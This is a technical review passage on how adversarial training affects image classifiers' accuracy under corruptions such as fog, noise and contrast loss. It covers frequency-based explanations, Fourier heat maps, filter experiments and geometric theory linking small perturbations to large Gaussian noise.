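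Two studies vary the radius but measure outcomes other than accuracy on corrupted images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses the released ResNet-50 series to study how well networks detect images unlike their training data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) is a theoretical study with a small training experiment. When the radius was 2% or 10% of the strength of the signal in the data, the transformer learned to fit its training examples under attack. At 50%, the training loss did not fall. This agrees with the finding that too large a radius prevents a network from learning useful features, but it does not show which radius would be best for a transformer on ImageNet-C.

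## Experiments that sort corruptions by spatial frequency

Even at the radius that works best on average, adversarial training makes a CIFAR-10 classifier better on noise and blur but more than ten points worse on fog and contrast loss. The main explanation is that these corruptions affect different spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A clear sky consists mostly of low frequencies, while fur and gravel, which change from pixel to pixel, contain many high ones.

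### Splitting an image into frequencies

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 splits into three parts.

| Part | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow wave | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Fast wave | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
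| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The energy of a wave is the sum of its squared values, which is 0.16 for the slow wave and 0.04 for the fast one.

Brightening the row adds the same amount to every pixel, so it changes only the average, the lowest frequency. Halving the contrast moves every pixel halfway to the average, which halves both waves. Because the slow wave is larger, it accounts for 80% of the change's energy. Photographs also have most of their energy at low frequencies, so contrast loss is a low-frequency corruption, even though it weakens fine detail and broad shapes in the same proportion. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel has, on average, equal energy at every frequency, so a much larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph.

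In a full image the waves also run in different directions, and a pair of numbers (i, j) gives each wave's frequency down and across the image.

### The low-frequency hypothesis

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed that adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation both push a network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones. Such a network should do better on corruptions that mainly alter fine detail, such as noise and many blurs, but worse in fog and at low contrast, which alter the low frequencies.

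They first checked whether the corruptions divide in this way. For each corruption C in CIFAR-10-C, they subtracted the original image X from the corrupted one and computed the average size of the difference at each frequency:

average over X of |F(C(X) − X)[i, j]|

Here F is the Fourier transform. Fog and contrast loss were concentrated at low frequencies. Noise and many of the blurs had far more energy at high frequencies, the blurs because they remove fine detail.

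Yin and colleagues then compared three Wide ResNets: a standard one, one trained with Gaussian noise augmentation and one trained adversarially. The adversarially trained network is almost certainly the network of Mądry and colleagues that Ford and colleagues reported on, because the scores match to within about a tenth of a point. These experiments can help explain the earlier result, but they do not independently replicate it.

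### Fourier heat maps

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network makes mistakes when someone adds a single wave to its input. The altered image is

X + r · v · U(i, j)

where U(i, j) is a wave of length 1, v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. Yin and colleagues repeated this for every frequency, measured the error on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images each time, and drew the results as a coloured square with the lowest frequencies in the centre. They used v = 4 in each colour channel, which moves a typical value by about an eighth of the full range, four times the usual ℓ∞ training radius.

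The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the very lowest. On ImageNet, noise augmentation changed the heat map of a ResNet-50 in the same way, but Yin and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

Real corruptions alter many frequencies at once, so they also tested bands of frequencies by filtering random noise to keep only low or only high frequencies. They rescaled the noise to an ℓ2 norm of 8 so that it differed only in frequency. The standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two on noise from the narrow lowest band, but did far worse than the other two on high-frequency noise.

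*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) still uses heat maps to compare networks with many of their weights removed. It counts a frequency as low if |i| + |j| is at most 8, which is a much wider band than the lowest band in the noise experiment. "Low-frequency robustness" can therefore refer to different ranges of frequencies in different papers.

### Removing frequencies with a filter

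The clearest evidence comes from networks that receive only part of the frequency spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained one network with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from every image, and another with a mild high-pass filter, which removes some of the lowest frequencies. The table gives the standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in per cent and how much each alternative differs from it in percentage points.

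| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Noise augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 96.3 | −9.0 | −2.6 | −3.9 | −2.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | −17.3 | −18.0 | −8.1 | −1.9 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | −5.3 | −25.2 | −13.1 | −4.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | −7.9 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −2.2 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | −0.3 | −3.6 | +5.3 | −8.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | +23.4 | +23.7 | +30.9 | −9.4 |
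| Pixelate | 73.2 | +12.1 | +16.7 | +18.4 | −10.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | +15.0 | +24.6 | +6.7 | −14.0 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | +14.5 | +28.8 | +5.7 | −18.1 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | +3.7 | +5.6 | +5.7 | −9.7 |

The low-pass filter reproduces much of the pattern without any adversarial images. It also raises average accuracy by more than adversarial training does, while reducing clean accuracy by less than half as much. But it helps much less than adversarial training against noise. The filter keeps 225 of the 1,024 frequencies, so about 22% of the energy of pixel-by-pixel noise still reaches the network. The adversarially trained network must either ignore more frequencies than the filter removes or tolerate more noise at the frequencies it uses.

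The evidence on contrast in this table is weak. The adversarially trained network trails the standard one by 5.3 points, less than it does on clean images. The gap was 15 points in the test by Ford and colleagues because their standard network scored ten points higher on contrast than the one here.

Filters had clearer effects on ImageNet. A high-pass filter raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at low contrast, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise. A low-pass filter lowered accuracy to 40.3% in fog and 34.7% at low contrast, but raised it to 49.0% under noise. So the frequencies a network uses do affect which corruptions it withstands.

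### Accuracy against high-frequency energy

To compare all the corruptions at once, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of each one's energy lies at high frequencies:

share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

The filter H removes the lowest frequencies and keeps a 27 by 27 square of the 32 by 32 frequencies. Uniform brightening changes only the image's average, so the share of its energy that H keeps is 0. For noise with equal energy at every frequency, the share is 27²/32², or about 0.71.

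They plotted each corruption's share against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network. With adversarial training, noise augmentation and the low-pass filter, accuracy rose more on corruptions with a larger share. With the high-pass filter, accuracy fell more on those corruptions.

### The fog-noise counterexample

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes CIFAR-10 images at each frequency, then generated random noise with matching strengths. They trained a network on images with this "fog noise" and tested it on the fog images in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

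| Fog severity | Standard | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise made the network worse at every severity, by 28 points at the strongest. It averaged 75.5%, close to the 71.9% of the network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise. Yet its heat map showed it had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

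This rules out the simplest form of the hypothesis, that training on changes at certain frequencies protects a network against any corruption at those frequencies. It also means that a good heat map at low frequencies does not guarantee good accuracy in fog. The filter experiments remain valid, as does the link between ignoring fine detail and resisting noise and blur. Yin and colleagues describe the connection as strongest for high-frequency corruptions.

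These experiments suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

Another possible reason is that the fog corruption fades the photograph as well as adding a cloud pattern, while fog noise only adds a pattern. A network that has learned to disregard added patterns has had no practice with faded objects, and may disregard them too. The experiment did not separate the effect of fading from that of the added pattern.

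### More varied augmentation

Data augmentation can avoid the trade-off between noise and fog. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the benchmark, and trained the same Wide ResNet with the remaining transformations. This network averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, almost nine points above the standard network, and improved on every corruption except pixelation. Accuracy rose to 94.6% in fog and 95.3% at low contrast.

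With the standard network instead of AlexNet as the baseline for mCE, AutoAugment scored 64, noise augmentation 98 and adversarial training 108. The adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy than the standard network but is worse by this measure, on which the baseline scores 100. The standard network makes few errors under brightness changes, and the adversarially trained network makes about two and a half times as many, which raises its mCE considerably.

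On the heat map, the network trained with AutoAugment was less robust than the standard network at some frequencies. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) combined two networks, one specialised in robustness to high-frequency corruptions and the other to low-frequency ones. This improved accuracy on ImageNet-C without lowering it on clean images.

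### Which frequencies adversarially trained networks use

Later work supports the claim that adversarially trained networks rely on low frequencies. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, tested networks on images with only the lowest frequencies and gradually added higher ones. A standard network's accuracy on clean images kept improving as more frequencies were added, while an adversarially trained network's soon levelled off.

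Adversarial training also changes which frequencies matter in an attack. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations were spread across all frequencies when they targeted the standard network, but were concentrated at low frequencies when they targeted the adversarially trained one. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) similarly reports that the middle and high frequencies of an adversarial image cause most of the errors in a standard network, while the low and middle frequencies cause most of them in an adversarially trained network.

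The difference may be smaller for large images. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 network did.

Resisting attacks does not seem to require a bias against fine detail. Zhang and colleagues added a module that helps an adversarially trained ResNet-18 use fine detail, and its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 81.3% on clean images and from 47.1% to 48.3% under AutoAttack. They did not test the modified network on fog or other corruptions.

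Relying on low frequencies also does little to make a network resist attacks. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks that researchers deliberately biased towards low frequencies. The networks came to rely on low frequencies much more, but became only modestly more robust to attacks.

### Changing the bias directly

Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, altered a network's frequency preference during training. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how much each pixel matters to the prediction, and computed its Fourier transform. For a single row with frequency strengths M₁ (lowest) to Mₗ (highest), the bias towards low frequencies is

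B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · Mₗ^αₗ

where the exponents α fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. B therefore increases when low frequencies grow stronger relative to high ones. Adding −λ log B to the training loss pushes the network towards low frequencies if λ is positive and towards high ones if it is negative.

They applied this to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 for all adversarial training. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

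| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 48.7 |
| Standard, pushed to low frequencies | 93.1 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
| One-step attack, pushed to high frequencies | 83.2 | 67.2 | 50.9 | 62.9 |
| One-step attack | 84.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| One-step attack, pushed to low frequencies | 79.9 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 76.6 |
| PGD | 79.3 | 56.4 | 41.2 | 75.2 |

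Among networks trained with the one-step attack, the push towards low frequencies raised accuracy on noise and lowered it on fog and contrast, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also raised accuracy under a PGD attack from almost zero to 46.3%, so either the shift in frequency or the new resistance to attack could explain the results on corruptions. In standard training, where resistance to PGD stayed at zero, the push improved accuracy on noise but barely changed it on fog.

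Chan and colleagues also scored all 19 corruptions by their bias towards low frequencies. This score has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how much PGD training lowers accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the standard network's accuracy on each corruption predicts the change almost as well, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. PGD training raises accuracy most where the standard network is weakest, which happens to be on high-frequency corruptions such as noise, so a plot of accuracy change against frequency overstates how much frequency explains.

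The PGD-trained network scores between 69% and 78% on 17 of the 19 corruptions and well below that range on the other two, fog and contrast. The standard network is almost equally accurate on contrast, frost and motion blur, but PGD training lowers accuracy by 34 points on contrast, 6 on frost and 4 on motion blur. The standard network's accuracy therefore cannot fully explain the size of the drop.

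Low frequency does not fully explain the results either. Brightness and saturation changes are about as low-frequency as contrast loss, but the PGD-trained network reaches 76% on both, only three points below its clean accuracy. Fog and contrast loss fade the picture, while brightening mostly does not. This fits the idea that adversarially trained networks have trouble with faded objects, but none of these studies tested it directly.

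### Tests without adversarial training

If reliance on low frequencies causes the weakness in fog, ordinary networks that rely on them should have it too. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that standard ResNet-50s relied on a few low frequencies for most decisions in tasks where texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Even the mildest fog reduced these networks' accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, the standard network used a wider range of frequencies, and fog hardly affected it.

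Noise-trained networks with a provable guarantee also have this weakness. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The vote gives a certified radius, an ℓ2 distance within which no change to the image can alter the label. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the average radius on corrupted images in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, counting the radius as zero wherever the label was wrong.

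| Test images | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, FourierMix | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Middle-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

FourierMix, an augmentation method introduced in the same paper, randomly changes the strength and position of the waves at all frequencies, and is combined with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Because it makes existing waves stronger or weaker, it exposes the network to some faded patterns, which fog noise does not. It enlarged the radius on every group of corruptions, but most of the weakness to low-frequency corruptions remained. Under those corruptions, the radius rose from 65% to 72% of the clean radius on CIFAR-10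 and from 26% to 32% on ImageNet.

A network's frequency bias poorly predicts its overall robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper measured low-frequency bias in their 48 ResNet-50s as the share of clean accuracy that remains when an image keeps only its lowest frequencies. Across all the networks, they found no meaningful correlation between this bias and average robustness to corruptions and other difficult images. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a stronger low-frequency bias tended to be less robust. This does not contradict the trade-off, because an average over many corruptions can hide opposite effects on noise and fog. The adversarially trained networks also differed in their training attacks, so the bias itself may not have lowered their robustness.

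### Vision transformers trained on blur or noise

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a transformer on images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Elsewhere in this literature, adversarial training means training on image changes that an attacker has searched for because they are the most damaging. Their results therefore concern training on corruptions, not adversarial training in the usual sense.

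The networks were trained on 10,000 ImageNet images for each corruption and strength, and tested on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. It made almost no difference on noisy images, and training on noise made almost no difference on blurred ones. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer between low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions, because a blurred image contains mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues instead classify corruptions by the frequencies they change, and blur mainly changes high ones. By that definition, both corruptions are high-frequency, so the lack of transfer is evidence against sorting corruptions by frequency alone. The Wide ResNets that Yin and colleagues trained on noise from the start improved by 24 points on glass blur and 6 on Gaussian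 blur, but got worse on motion blur. Briefly fine-tuning a transformer already trained on millions of images may change it too little for such side effects to appear.

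## Theory: what resistance to small changes implies about large ones

Adversarial training at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 makes a CIFAR-10 classifier much more accurate on images with Gaussian noise whose ℓ2 norm is 22 to 55 times that radius. The frequency experiments help explain which corruptions benefit, but not why training on such small changes to images should help with much larger ones. Ford and colleagues gave a geometric explanation that covers only Gaussian noise. It is exact for linear classifiers and a good approximation for several neural networks.

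### The half-space formula

A linear classifier with two labels divides the space of all possible images with a flat boundary. If it classifies a clean image correctly, and noise doesn't change the correct label, its errors are all the images on the far side of the boundary, a set called a half-space. Let d be the distance from the clean image to the boundary.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because movement parallel to the boundary cannot cross it. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so this part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The classifier makes an error when the number exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate μ is

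μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, from the clean image. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, its typical length would be only 0.17. A classifier of large images can therefore be right 99% of the time in heavy noise and still fail when an image is changed too slightly to see.

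The formula also gives the error rate under noise when the distance is known. In the table, 0.04 and 0.10 are the mildest and strongest noise levels in CIFAR-10-C, and 0.38 is the strongest in ImageNet-C.

| Distance to nearest error | Error rate at σ = 0.04 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.6% | 30.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 15.9% | 39.6% |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 2.3% | 29.9% |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 9.4% |

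Moving the decision boundary from 0.05 to 0.2 away from the image cuts the error rate at σ = 0.10 from 31% to 2%, although both distances are tiny compared with the length of the noise vector. At σ = 0.38, the same move cuts the error rate only from 45% to 30%. This fits the smaller benefit of adversarial training on ImageNet-C.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had already extended the idea to curved boundaries. It showed that a classifier whose boundary curves only slightly can tolerate random noise about √n times as large as the smallest damaging change, where n is the number of colour values in the image.

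### How closely neural networks follow it

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean image. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the linear prediction based on the errors in noise.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the prediction, with its nearest errors further away than its accuracy in noise implied. Adversarial training increased both this distance and the tolerated noise, but it affected the distance more, while noise augmentation affected the tolerated noise more. The distance gained through adversarial training therefore seems to improve accuracy in noise less than the formula predicts. The PGD attack can miss the nearest error and so overstate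 the distance, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

The fit can also be poor for a single photograph, since a prediction based on one wrong label can miss a much closer error with another. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". By the formula, the nearest such error should be at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could end in any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Under the same formula, an error that close would correspond to a 38% error rate in the noise.

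### The handwritten-digit exception

The formula fails badly for the adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues. Given an average error rate of 21.8% at σ = 0.3, the formula predicts that the network's nearest error is about 0.23 away, compared with 0.56 for the more accurate standard network. But a change with an ℓ2 length of 0.23 cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.23, and the adversarially trained network withstands most attacks that alter every pixel by up to 0.3.

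Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the network thresholds pixels using three filters in its first layer. Two output zero until a pixel's value passes 0.3, and the third outputs zero until the value passes 0.7. Above 0.3, the filters' large weights override the signal from the rest of the layer.

On black-and-white digits, pixel changes of up to 0.3 rarely switch a filter on or off, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 raises about 16% of black pixels above 0.3. The network's output therefore barely changes within the training limit but changes abruptly beyond it, unlike a linear classifier's. When Ford and colleagues restricted the noise to the 100 directions in which digits vary most, the adversarially trained network was 47.1% accurate, compared with 63.3% for the standard network.

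### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for an error set of any shape. Suppose a noisy copy of an image lands in the error set with probability μ, where μ is below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then states that

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when the error set is a half-space. Among all error sets that the noise hits equally often, a half-space leaves the noisy images as far as possible from an error. The name comes from an older problem, enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, for which the best shape is a circle.

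With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier. A more general form gives the share that lie within any distance ε:

share within ε ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

For ε = 0.5, the share is at least Φ(−2.33 + 5), or 99.6%. So even if a classifier is 99% accurate on images with this noise, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can make it misclassify nearly all of them.

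The inequality limits the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image. For example, a classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land beyond 5.71. The clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, while a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from one, which is within the inequality's limit.

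If the correct region shrinks to a radius of 0.5, the classifier withstands every ℓ2 attack of up to 0.5 on the clean image but mislabels practically every noisy copy. So resistance to small changes around a clean image does not by itself guarantee anything about noise this large. The link between resistance to small changes and resistance to large noise depends on the decision boundary being roughly flat.

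Resistance to small changes around noisy images guarantees accuracy in noise. For noise with σ = 0.1, if the median noisy copy of an image is 0.3 from the nearest error, the inequality limits the error rate to Φ(−3), or 0.13%. To measure these distances, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy with PGD. For all five networks they tested, the distances were close to the maximum that the inequality allows for their error rates in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing errors in noise.

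Ford and colleagues conclude that improving a classifier's adversarial robustness must also improve its robustness to large random changes. This follows when the attacks start from noisy images. Adversarial training uses attacks that start from clean images, so the evidence that it also protects against noise comes from the experiments.

### Why the argument stops short of fog

The half-space formula relies on noise that spreads equally in all directions. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, analysed Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Let w be the direction that points straight at the boundary, with length 1, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records the strength of the noise in each direction. For a linear classifier, the error rate becomes

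μ = Φ(−d / √(wᵀΣw))

Distance alone no longer determines the error rate when noise is confined to a few directions. Noise with the same typical length of 5.54, but confined to 31 of the 3,072 directions, such as some of the lowest frequencies, has a standard deviation of about 1 in each of them. If w is one of those directions, a classifier whose nearest error is 0.23 away mislabels 41% of noisy copies, compared with 1% when the noise is spread evenly over all directions. If w is at right angles to all 31, the noise never causes an error.

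Franceschi and colleagues proved that the same dependence holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat boundaries. Adversarial training could therefore move the boundary further away but still increase errors under low-frequency noise by making the network depend more on low frequencies. Yin and colleagues observed both changes in an adversarially trained network, but their fog-noise experiment shows that frequency is not the whole explanation.

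Fog and contrast loss are not Gaussian noise at all, since they move the picture in a particular direction. If a corruption moves it by a vector v, a linear classifier makes an error when

‖v‖ cos θ > d

where θ is the angle between v and the direction straight at the boundary. The strongest fog in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by 10.20 on average. With d = 0.23, any angle below 88.7 degrees causes an error. Increasing d to 0.5 lowers the limit only to 87.2 degrees. Whether the classifier survives the fog depends almost entirely on the direction of the change, which a distance from the boundary does not reveal.

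Blur and snow also move an image far in directions that depend on the picture or on the program that generates the corruption. The geometric argument gives no useful bound for any of these corruptions. Ford and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

### When resisting one change rules out resisting another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. Their result concerns an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature and n faint ones:

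- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- Each faint feature follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√n for some constant α.

Each faint feature is almost uninformative on its own, but with α = 2, a classifier that takes the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, enough to move the average of every faint feature from yη to −yη. For large n, this hardly affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose absolute values sum to at most 2, enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back, but too little to affect many faint ones. According to the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, no better than always giving the same label.

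The proof compares two altered examples. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters an example labelled +1, the strong feature still looks like +1 and the faint ones look like −1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an example labelled −1, the result looks exactly the same. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so its accuracies on them add up to 100%. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so its overall accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%.

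A second theorem applies to ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts. In a version of the task with shifts of up to three pixels, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against the ℓ∞ attack and another can do so against the shifts, but no single classifier can have an average error much below 42.5% over both.

These theorems don't carry over directly to average-case corruptions, because the attackers choose their changes according to the correct label. Suppose n is 3,072 and each feature changes by 2η with a random sign. The changes mostly cancel out, and the classifier that adds up the faint features is still right about 97.7% of the time. A random ℓ1 change of total size 2 barely affects it either. One classifier can therefore handle the random versions of both attacks, although no classifier can handle the worst cases of both.

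The mechanism can still matter for a corruption that moves many features the same way. Adding 2η to every feature, like a slight uniform brightening, makes the same classifier predict +1 for nearly every example, so it gets about half of them wrong. The ℓ∞-robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, is unaffected, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that adversarial training must do harm in fog. It shows that features reliable under one kind of change can be unreliable under another.

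Tramèr and Boneh point out that such distributions are much simpler than real data. Even on their task, a nonlinear classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks if the limits are different. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training one network against several attacks usually produced 5 to 10 points more error than training a separate network for each. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports networks with non-trivial guarantees against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes at once, though a guarantee for one norm did not automatically extend to the others.

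### Later results linking noise and attacks

Accuracy in noise can produce a guarantee against attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated the certified radius for randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. With two labels, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the winning label's share of the votes. This is the half-space formula with p = 1 − μ, and here it is a guarantee because a half-space is the worst case for the vote.

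With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet classifier in "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" was right on 67% of clean images, and its answer was both correct and certified against every ℓ2 change shorter than 0.5 on 49% of images. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, not to the network's answer on a single image. It also derives resistance to attacks from accuracy under noise, whereas the case for adversarial training needs the reverse implication.

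Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested how training with noise affects adversarial robustness when data is almost unlimited. They trained a network on 66 million drawings of curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 during training raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.15 from 12.9% to 92.8%. They expected a smaller benefit on photographs, which have more dimensions, less training data and less certain labels.

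Training can also target performance between the average and the worst case. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training classifiers to resist most perturbations instead of all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* explains that this weaker requirement need not reduce clean accuracy in the high-dimensional settings they analysed. It also needs no more training examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness can need arbitrarily many more. Some of the accuracy loss from adversarial training may therefore result from protecting against rare changes that corruption tests would hardly ever sample.

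### A bound for other image distributions

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, tried to prove that adversarial robustness helps with shifted data in general. They measured the shift by Wasserstein distance, which is how far images must move to turn one distribution into the other. If changes of up to 2r raise or lower the loss on training images by at most ε on average, their theorem limits the extra loss on any distribution within distance r. The limit is ε plus a sampling term, which is roughly

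M · √[ (2n)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 / N ]

where M is the largest possible loss, n the number of colour values, N the number of training images, and D the largest ℓ1 distance between two images.

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and N is 50,000. Even an exponent of 2 would make the sampling term about 23 times the largest possible loss. The actual exponent is in the thousands, because D can approach 3,072 and r is at most 1 in the ℓ∞ version, so the theorem gives no usable limit for these images. Yi and colleagues also exclude distributions far from the training data, such as cartoons for a network trained on photographs.

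In their experiments on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, ℓ∞ training raised a ResNet-34's average accuracy from 57.8% to 73.8%, but lowered its accuracy on fog from 67.0% to 41.0% and on contrast changes from 36.8% to 16.1%. They suggest that fog, brightness and contrast changes rescale the adversarial perturbation.

The reported accuracy on ImageNet-C rises from 15.0% to 36.3% with ℓ2 training. Most of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline. The standard network's 15.0% is implausibly low, since the published mCE of a standard ResNet-18, a smaller network, corresponds to an accuracy of about 33%.

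### How adversarial training changes the features a network uses

Adversarial training can also make a classifier rely on misleading clues, such as a water background in pictures of water birds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses this for linear regression, where adversarial training in effect penalises large weights. The penalty depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights for ℓ2 attacks and on the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks.

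Suppose the background almost always matches the bird. Putting a weight of 1 on the bird gives an ℓ2 norm of 1, while splitting that weight equally between bird and background gives about 0.71, so ℓ2 training favours using both. The sum of absolute values is 1 either way, so ℓ∞ training does not favour using both unless the background feature has a larger scale. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did, especially after ℓ2 training.

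Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. When the misleading feature matched the label only moderately often, ℓ∞ perturbations made linear classifiers rely on it less. When it almost always matched, the perturbations still helped if the true feature was easier to separate. These results concern changed backgrounds in simplified data, not corrupted images, but they give another reason why the effect of adversarial training depends on the norm and on the kind of change at test time.

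## Tests with fog, snow and other effects optimised to cause errors

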